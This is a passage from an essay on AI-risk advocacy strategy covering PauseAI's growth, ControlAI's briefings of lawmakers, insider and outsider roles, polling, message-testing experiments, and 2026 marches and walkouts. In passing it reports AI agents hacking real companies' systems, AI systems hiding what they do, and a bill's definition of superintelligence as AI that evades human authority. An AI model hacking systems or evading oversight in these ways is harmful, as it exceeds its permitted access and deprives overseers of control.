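The writers Mark and Paul Engler use the term "moment of the whirlwind" for a time when an event suddenly draws far more people into a movement than it normally has. For a short time, politicians will consider things they had ruled out. Da Rui and Fournes argue that only an organised movement can use such a moment, so someone has to train volunteers and set up local groups before the crisis comes.

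In June 2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI, or roughly 46 a week. In the week Jacob Coxon resigned that year, 681 people signed up, almost 15 times as many. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, according to Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, said that many existing volunteers had also decided to give far more time.

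This is evidence that PauseAI could respond quickly, but signing up takes little effort and does not show that someone will still be active months later. Da Rui and Fournes had written in June that newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation as a whole could absorb them.

Other people used the same moment without a mass movement. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a magazine report about Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Mowshowitz also writes that reading the book convinced Greg Casar, a sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, of the danger.

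These meetings are evidence that politicians respond to public attention, and that it doesn't take an organised movement to exploit it. A movement may matter more when news coverage has faded but a bill is still in committee.

### PauseAI's size and money

In 2025, PauseAI had chapters in 13 countries and over 600 members. By autumn 2026, it had groups in 17 countries. Its French chapter is the first to support itself, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff. It opened ten local groups in about six months.

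PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and June 2026. The Future of Life Institute spent about $17 million in 2024 alone, or about $600,000 every 13 days. PauseAI's spending was low partly because some of its work was unpaid, including two years of full-time work by Fournes.

Da Rui and Fournes said in June that PauseAI would run out of money in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to expand in every area. PauseAI survived past October, and PauseAI UK held a "March Against AI Extinction" on 21 November, which Shapira (2026) advertised with *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* It is unclear how much money PauseAI has now.

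PauseAI US received a $200,000 grant, according to *PauseAI US* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published in May. Gates (2026) writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups in general were still very underfunded in late November. Gates, who founded one such group, Humans in Control, argues that new money would be most useful within weeks.

Fournes is at least 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, is less hopeful about growth on existing resources. In mid-2026 he counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up when asked. Britain has 650 parliamentary constituencies, so most MPs would have had none of these people as constituents. Miller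 hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and gave PauseAI UK about a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the world if its staff and funding stay the same.

Money may not be the only limit on PauseAI's support. The reader from CeSIA pointed out that many more people had supported the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people agree with a pause but do not want to be associated with the group. Fournes replied that PauseAI reaches fewer people because it has far less money and a smaller network. He admitted that some prominent scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from its campaigns to protect a middle-ground position.

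### How worried the public already is

PauseAI's plan assumes that many people are already worried about AI and mainly need organising. Polls have shown worry for years. Soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023, between 58% and 61% of Americans polled by YouGov supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. That August, 82% of American adults in a poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute said the country should develop AI slowly and deliberately.

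By the autumn of 2026, nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, according to a national poll that Mowshowitz quotes. He also cites a survey by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, in which 80% of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even when the question mentioned the risk from China.

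The pollsters asked different questions, so their results do not show how quickly opinion has changed. But most Americans said in 2023 that they wanted slower AI development, and the government did not slow it. Movement-builders conclude that public opinion has no effect until someone organises it. Another possibility is that many respondents rarely thought about the subject and simply agreed with the pollster.

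Shor asked voters how important 39 issues were, and AI ranked 22nd, about level with crime. By then, its importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. An AP-NORC poll from the same season also ranked AI in the middle. A middle rank still has some political value, since politicians regularly campaign on crime.

But a pause may need far more attention than transparency rules would. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the altruistic career advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts have the necessary knowledge and a handful of factories make the most complex machines. The author thinks stopping the race would require AI risk to be one of the country's top two or three concerns.

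People who are worried about AI do not necessarily tell their representatives. By 2025, surveys had found that about four fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms, but when an Australian volunteer met a politician's staffer that year, the staffer said that no constituent had ever raised the subject. PauseAI exists to get worried people to contact their representatives, and it can probably do so with those who are worried enough to write a letter or attend a meeting.

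PauseAI UK does not regard persuading the public as its main strength, and expects people to become worried mainly because of progress in AI. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence first, and that more people will reach that point as AI becomes more capable. The jump in sign-ups in September 2026 fits this account. But the account also implies that the movement's growth depends on alarming events, which must happen early enough to leave time for a treaty.

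## The case for dividing the work between insiders and outsiders

When alarming events lead people to protest, politicians need something to pass, and PauseAI relies on policy organisations to have a bill or treaty ready. Those organisations may need voters who will demand it. On this view, campaigners do not have to choose between the two routes, but they must avoid getting in each other's way.

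### Bill Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes take their version of this idea from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer argued in his Movement Action Plan that movements need people in four roles at once to last, and that they tend to stall when one role is empty or crowds out the rest.

Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes count as citizens the scientists and communicators who inform the public, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the science educator Rob Miles. Reformers brief politicians and draft policy. In AI safety, groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fill this role. Change agents organise concerned citizens into local groups and coalitions, and PauseAI sees itself in this role. Rebels force an issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance. Da Rui and Fournes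 give this role to groups that build on general hostility to AI.

Many people would call PauseAI a rebel because it holds protests. Its leaders reply that they protest to show how many serious supporters they have, not to defy the authorities. They care about the label because parts of the industry try to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and PauseAI would lose credibility if people saw it the same way.

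Da Rui and Fournes admit that the scheme is "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law". A donor cannot use it to work out how much money each role needs. It is also convenient for PauseAI, which finds that its own role is the neglected one. The roles also overlap in practice. ControlAI counts as a reformer, but it has set up local Citizens Chapters and helped people send over 195,000 messages to American officials.

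### ControlAI's briefings

In late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament, ControlAI began giving British lawmakers blunt briefings on the risk of extinction from AI. Leticia García Martínez describes her part in this work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

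At first she looked for politicians already interested in AI. That was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction, and kept following up when they did not answer. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. Each briefing lasted about 45 minutes, and she tried to end by asking which colleague she should see next.

Most of the politicians knew little about the subject beyond using a chatbot now and then. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study AI.

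García Martínez begins by showing the politician the 2023 statement, and the names of its signatories, in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If she opened by saying herself that AI might kill everyone, the politician would ask her to prove it. She then explains that developers grow modern AI from data instead of writing it line by line, and understand little of what happens inside it. She points out that engineers and drug companies have to show that a bridge or a medicine is safe before the public uses it. She also brings newspaper articles, and polling in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Finally, she asks the politician to sign a public statement.

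People had warned ControlAI that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded, but one in three did. The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, though its wording on the remedy is milder. Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but do not ask for a ban.

According to lgonza and a co-author in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, ControlAI's statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About three staff did the work, in more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters went on to sign. For comparison, Zero Hour, a climate campaign that relies on pressure from constituents, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentary supporters.

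The comparison is limited because its authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclose, and because they measured how fast campaigns collected names, not whether the campaigns changed the law. Of the eight campaigns they compared with ControlAI, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask had the clearest legislative success, as it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support. The Big Ask is a better example of insiders and outsiders working together than any AI campaign so far.

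ControlAI's outside pressure has done less so far. The same authors estimate that emails from the public won only five to ten of the 125 signatures. They also found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Backbenchers can raise a subject, but ministers control most of what becomes law.

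Supporters in Parliament have nevertheless gone beyond signatures and proposed legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted that bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage the country's security because it can override or evade human authorities.

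Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. They were fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement, but they were asking for much more. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

Burnham has since moved some way towards the campaigners. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the start of December 2026, he said humans must always keep control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on the subject, and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year. He called for developers to be open about risks and for independent experts to check their work, but this falls well short of a ban. Downing Street said his concern came from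 talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. People working inside government therefore have at least as good a claim to the credit as ControlAI.

The campaign is newer abroad. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and has more than 30 Canadian supporters. One employee in Canada, Samuel Buteau, briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, and ControlAI has testified before four Canadian parliamentary committees.

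### Nate Soares on plain speech

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks other insiders should be this blunt. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

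The guests had clearly misjudged the official. But the official was already worried, so the dinner is not evidence that blunt speech persuades people who are not worried.

Soares also argues that modest proposals can undermine the warning behind them. SB 1047, a California bill, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for tougher rules, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, but Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He writes that asking for an annual report would look "fishy" if the bill's supporters really expected everyone to die.

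He concedes that the veto fits both explanations. His better evidence is the response to his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does not soften its message. He thinks they asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The drafter of SB 1047 was surprised by the response, but noted that even if frankness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

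Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, though some praised it privately. A frank insider can apparently convince politicians without getting them to say so in public, as da Rui and Fournes would expect.

The warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026 tested Soares's advice on a much larger scale. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* reported alarm in both parties. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

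Frankness was probably not the only reason for the reaction. The warnings came from people who had built the technology, soon after AI agents had broken into another company's systems. A lobbyist using the same words might get less attention, which is why García Martínez starts with other people's names. Soares recommends being frank about content but accepts that an arrogant delivery can cause a backlash.

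### Losing access

Each side can make the other's job harder, even when it does its own well. An official may stop meeting a moderate organisation if she associates it with people who shout down dinners, or with violence. Da Rui and Fournes think an association with violence can be reversed if they act quickly, but would be catastrophic if they do not. They have committed PauseAI to publicly disowning any group that advocates violence.

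Insiders can protect themselves in a similar way, by keeping separate names, staff and tactics. This works only if officials can tell the groups apart, which is hard when even PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name. Peaceful protest does not seem to have made policymakers unwilling to associate with PauseAI, as sixty of them signed an open letter from its British chapter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

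Outsiders can also make certain language safer for insiders to use. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article from Social Change Lab, credits Extinction Rebellion's disruption of central London in 2019 with getting the UK Parliament to adopt the phrase "climate emergency". Experiments and surveys can test whether disruptive groups usually help moderate ones in this way, which is known as the radical flank effect.

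### Settling for less

Insiders may also accept a law that outsiders consider almost worthless. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow the most advanced AI. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A reformer in 2023 would have been delighted with such an offer from an AI company.

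Greg Casar, a sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, answered the Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown by saying that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti had already rejected pacing in September, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing to reduce the threat.

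If he is right, reformers who help pass a pacing law gain very little. But if researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer, or governments could use it to negotiate, the law would be worth a good deal. The two sides are unlikely to agree on this in advance.

Reformers and outsiders can still avoid a fight over a weaker law if reformers describe it as a first step and outsiders keep asking for the rest. Da Rui and Fournes say that the voters they organise would help any serious safety policy, not just a pause. Insiders can also make the larger demand themselves. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to lead the way to an international moratorium on superintelligence. The remaining danger is that legislators will pass the weaker law and consider the subject closed.

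### Bills that divide supporters

Cooperation is hardest when one group's bill would undo another's work. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from writing or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. That could have suspended laws such as California's SB 53, which reformers regard as a foundation for stricter rules. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office, announced a letter against the provision from state legislators in 42 states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that itself works through legislators, publicised the letter (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*).

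The split over this draft was not between insiders and outsiders. Both can tolerate a federal law weaker than they wanted, but they have a reason to fight one that also removes existing protections. Drafters could avoid some of these fights by first asking other groups what they could not accept.

Groups that disagree about one bill can also cooperate on another. Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in 2026, but ControlAI refuses to support such moratoriums because they do not address extinction. ControlAI still advised on his superintelligence bill, according to *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* on the Turkish news site Mynet.

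They want slightly different laws even there. Sanders's bill includes a pause, while ControlAI has shown congressional offices in both parties a draft that would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders plans to revive his bill in January. Supporters of the two texts will then have to combine them or compete for the same sponsors.

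## Whether a mass movement would stay focused on catastrophic AI risk

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who fear catastrophe. As an example of a demand that was already out of date, he gave a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A year later, Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause work on any system trained with at least that many operations.

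Leicht argues that useful AI policies keep changing and that a mass movement cannot keep changing with them. Its members cannot see whether the danger is shrinking, so they may not notice when they have gone off course. Causes that more people care about then take over the movement, which campaigners call capture. Once politicians learn that AI safety donors helped create the movement, they stop trusting public worry about AI, including worry that nobody paid for. Leicht also feared that experts would be blamed for what protesters did.

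John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, asked how Leicht dared to keep ordinary people out of a decision about their children's survival. Leicht replied that anyone may join the debate, and that he objects only to strategists incubating a movement. If the public feeling is real, he wrote, nobody needs to build one. Movement-builders would say that a movement does need to be built, because people have told pollsters for years that they are worried, with little political result.

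### Demands that go out of date

Leicht lists several changing conditions that determine which rules would work, such as how far Chinese models lag behind American ones and how much computing power goes into running a model rather than training it. A few experts can drop an obsolete demand quickly, but people who joined a movement because of that demand may see dropping it as a betrayal, and the movement may split.

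Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. He argues that nobody could then move that coalition on to another issue, and cites the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. One reader objected that much of the coalition came back within a decade under the same leader, saying that elites had thwarted Brexit. But the reader added that movements whose demands keep growing rarely produce good policy, so the example also supports Leicht's argument.

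PauseAI responds by making one demand that depends little on technical detail. It calls for a halt until developers can show that their systems are safe, which makes sense whether progress comes from larger training runs or better algorithms. Officials, rather than marchers, would have to define the halt and update the definition. PauseAI also gives its national groups charters that it can revoke, so a group that adopted a different cause could lose its place in the federation. The charters do not bind PauseAI's allies or the people who attend a march.

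Leicht is right that the threshold in Sanders's bill is outdated, but this matters less in a temporary measure, because the safety rules that replace it could be more precise.

A crude demand might also do little damage. Katja Grace (2026), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too little would be vastly worse than regulating it too much. She expects badly designed rules will very often just slow development by accident, which she considers the milder mistake. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would start again if the technology was as good as people hope.

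Some bad rules could do worse than slow things down, however. Leicht points out that getting companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use can look like a victory but be counterproductive. Karnofsky similarly worried in 2023 that a partial pause might let companies race ahead when it ended. Grace's argument therefore suits a halt on training, which would also cover internal models, better than a ban on releasing models.

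### Knowing whether it is working

Leicht thinks that being able to count deaths allows road-safety campaigners to move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. An AI risk movement would have no similar measure, because nobody can count the extinctions that a law has prevented.

Campaigners for a pause can at least check whether they have won, because companies will either stop training larger systems or carry on. They can also point to AI failures, which have become much easier to see since Leicht wrote. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an August petition, opens with an AI system from Meta that hacked a real company, and calls this the third such case in a few weeks. But a year with few incidents would not prove that the danger had passed, and a movement that relies on incidents could lose members just when AI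 systems had become better at hiding what they do.

### Who sets the agenda

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can attract a mass movement alone. He expects people to join because they fear for their jobs, care about the environment or dislike technology companies, and he expects populist politicians to encourage them as the 2028 presidential election approaches. An AI safety group can then tell a member of Congress that voters will reward her for backing its bill, but if those voters joined because of their electricity prices, she can please them more easily with a different bill.

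Grace thinks people around her exaggerate this danger. She writes that some of them treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that might do anything once it wakes up. Her view is an impression from conversations, so it is weak evidence of how crowds behave. She argues more convincingly that someone who thinks the present course is likely to end in disaster has less to fear from an unpredictable public than someone who thinks quiet lobbying is going well.

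Other campaigners want the public to bring its own concerns. Alex McCoy, who led work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, says campaigners have to "take side roads", and wants regular people to talk about AI in their own communities. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains video creators to explain AI risk. He thinks many people could follow the argument if experts stopped treating the explanation as a chore. Transformer's article concludes that the field may have to give up some control over its message.

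McCoy describes job losses, surveillance and data centres as results of one problem, the enormous power that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering. This gives people with different worries a reason to work together. But a government could solve that problem without making AI safer. It could tax the companies heavily, or take them over, and still lose control of a system it built itself.

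Leicht told Transformer that he fears AI safety will become part of an "omnicause" and then drop out of the laws that pass. He also said there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and admitted he has no solution to it.

Sharing control of the message has caused problems. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

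### Experiments on messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

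Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

This method forces people to choose, so it shows which messages are stronger but not whether the weaker ones work. Someone who found all four messages alarming still had to name one as the least compelling. A single message can also distort a theme's score. One message about an AI therapist who made a patient doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale. People who find a message compelling may still do nothing. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

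Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They attribute this to viewers knowing about Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings may have become more persuasive in 2026, when people could read about AI agents breaking into a real company. The test took place before those events.

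In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a larger experiment, a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in Britain. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The trial measured how willing people were to act on different harms from AI after reading about them.

| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
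| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean 14% of people would act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated preference. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening.

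Extinction came last in both the American and British tests. Jobs led in the American test, which did not include the environment as a theme, but did only moderately well in the British one. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab has also found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, so the issue that frightens people most may not be the one they will act on.

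Both experiments are better evidence about how to win a majority than about how to find activists, because they measured the general public and movements grow from small minorities. In a country with 50 million adults, a message that persuaded one in a thousand to join would bring in 50,000 recruits, but an experiment with 3,467 people would hardly detect the effect. PauseAI had its best week for sign-ups after a researcher warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

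Campaigners who talk about extinction probably do not harm other causes. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, stories about existential risk raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms. Leicht worries about the opposite case, where people join because of concerns about jobs or children and never come to care about catastrophe. The experiments were too short to test whether this happens.

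### The London march

The February 2026 march brought the two kinds of concern together. Alongside PauseAI's usual demand, Pull the Plug called for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should develop. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners against present and future harms need to work together to have an impact.

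Global Action Plan, an environmental group that had organised protests against data centres the same weekend, supported the march, and many marchers mentioned data centres and water use. Three women who write and illustrate picture books came because they believed AI was copying their work. A musician wanted a licensing system that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech about corporate power that hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, and one marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence said extinction was his main concern.

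Maxime Fournes told the crowd that people with different worries had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". The marchers did share that demand, which the organisers had settled beforehand, but they may not accept the same way of meeting it. An illustrator might be satisfied with a copyright law, and a climate campaigner with limits on water use, while PauseAI would still want its treaty. They can march together for now because a pause would slow the harms they each fear. The coalition would come under more strain if a government offered some of them what they wanted.

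The march reached people beyond the usual audience for AI policy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated the week's headlines, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it.

### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

On 20 October 2026, protesters in more than 50 American cities called for a moratorium on further AI development, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which cites the broadcaster France 24. A politician can infer little about turnout from the number of cities.

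The organiser, Irreplaceable, had 18 partner organisations. At least three of them, Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI. The others include the climate groups Sunrise Movement and Climate Defenders, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the union National Nurses United, and Food & Water Watch.

Catastrophic risk was still prominent. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes two senators and five current or former employees of AI companies, and most of the quotations are about AI killing people or escaping control. It then says the protesters refuse to sacrifice "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" to the industry's profits.

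The conditions for ending the freeze were broader than PauseAI's. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that organisers wanted new development to stop until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share in its economic benefits, and stronger safety protections. A government could meet much of this with an advisory panel and an annual payment to citizens, then argue that this justified restarting development. Only the safety condition concerns catastrophic risk, and it does not specify what developers would have to prove.

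Local organisers chose their own subjects. The students in Florida concentrated on surveillance, while those at the Colorado School of Mines talked about cheating, climate change and the shrinking job market for programmers. In Denver, the organiser of a protest outside the Public Utilities Commission demanded a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

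Jobs, schools and electricity joined the agenda within a few weeks of the warnings about extinction, much as Leicht expected. Contrary to his prediction, they did not push out the safety demand. Groups that had never worked on AI asked for a freeze, which goes well beyond the transparency rules that most AI safety lobbyists were seeking in 2025. Similarly, in August WeMove Europe, which campaigns on many subjects, petitioned the European Union to strengthen data protection and lead efforts towards a temporary pause until independent evaluators could confirm that the most powerful systems were safe.

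A partner can endorse a demand without putting many resources into it. A better test will come when Congress considers a specific bill and each organisation has to divide its staff time and money between the freeze and its older causes.

### Opponents of data centres

Far more people oppose local data centres than march about superintelligence. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data-centre projects, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures ended a project around the time some 300 people marched in London.

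The groups opposing data centres organised around local harms, not catastrophic AI risk. A movement that depended on them would have to make local demands, and a company blocked at one site could often build at another. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for AI, but a local ban would not require anyone to test a model or stop training it.

Groups that oppose data centres could still be useful to campaigners for AI risk measures. Their members know how to fill a public meeting, and Food & Water Watch shows that an organisation can oppose a local project and also ask Congress to ban superintelligence. Sherman wants to approach people worried about data centres directly, because he thinks they already feel that companies are changing their lives without asking. Nobody has measured how many of them would go on to write to Congress about superintelligence.

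### Party politics

In March 2026 the issue seemed to unite people across parties. The Pro-Human AI Declaration won support from the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and from Ralph Nader and Public Citizen on the left. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* describes the declaration's 34 principles, which include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power. The declaration's demands include labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

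Organisations have found it harder to stay together. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, reported that Humans First gave up on a bipartisan coalition in April and decided to work only with conservatives. It also reported that the group made Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, its chair, and that its progressive staff left to form their own organisation. Separate groups might reach more people, since each can speak to its own side, but the October walkout had no well-known conservative partner, and both sponsors of the superintelligence bill are on the left.

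Voters are less clearly divided. In David Shor's 2026 polling, large majorities in both parties wanted government action, and opposition to data centres crosses party lines. So far, polarisation has appeared mainly in campaign organisations and in Congress. It could spread to voters if they come to see a freeze as a left-wing idea.

This matters more for a pause than for modest measures, because a pause would need Republican votes in the Senate even if the president did not veto it. A reader of Transformer warned that a purely left-wing movement will not persuade a right-wing administration, and suggested telling populist conservatives that AI could take away their chance to improve their lives through their own work. In the American message test, the message about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A group seeking conservative support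 for testing rules could start with that message, which concerns a real catastrophic risk.

### Who pays for the movement

Leicht argues that a politician who hears from 5,000 campaigners is rarely interested in their votes alone, and takes them as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. They are much weaker evidence of that if donors recruited them. He credits real grassroots opposition with helping to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in the Senate in 2025, and thinks a movement built by AI safety donors on the populist right would have weakened that opposition. He adds that PauseAI was too small a part of the campaign for opponents to make an issue of its involvement.

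The Dossier later called Humans First astroturf, partly because the group's original incorporators worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky once worked). A grant to someone's employer does not prove that the donor wrote the message, and The Dossier has an obvious interest in discrediting the group. But Leicht had predicted that opponents would look for such links, and they found one within months.

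Other links are public. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration, gave PauseAI US a grant, and in March began an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute does this under its own name, so it is not astroturfing, but one donor is behind several efforts that seem separate. Pull the Plug is more open to attack. Its organisers told Formosa Deportiva that their backer works in the AI industry and wants to remain anonymous, so a hostile politician can speculate about the donor's motives without anyone being able to correct her.

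A movement that takes outside money can still have real members. Hundreds of people applied to PauseAI in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned, and nobody paid them to. Voters rejected data centres by secret ballot. Members of both parties responded to the September warnings even though critics had been talking about AI safety donors for months. The charge about donors probably works best on officials who already oppose regulation, who currently include much of the Trump administration.

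Leicht wants AI safety funders to stay well away from movement-building, while Gates wants more money to go to it, partly because underfunded groups can become too cautious to act when they could. Both may be right, because the same grant can pay for an organiser and give an opponent something to attack. Groups can reduce the damage by naming their donors and raising money from members, as PauseAI's French chapter does on a small scale.

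### Narrow groups instead of a movement

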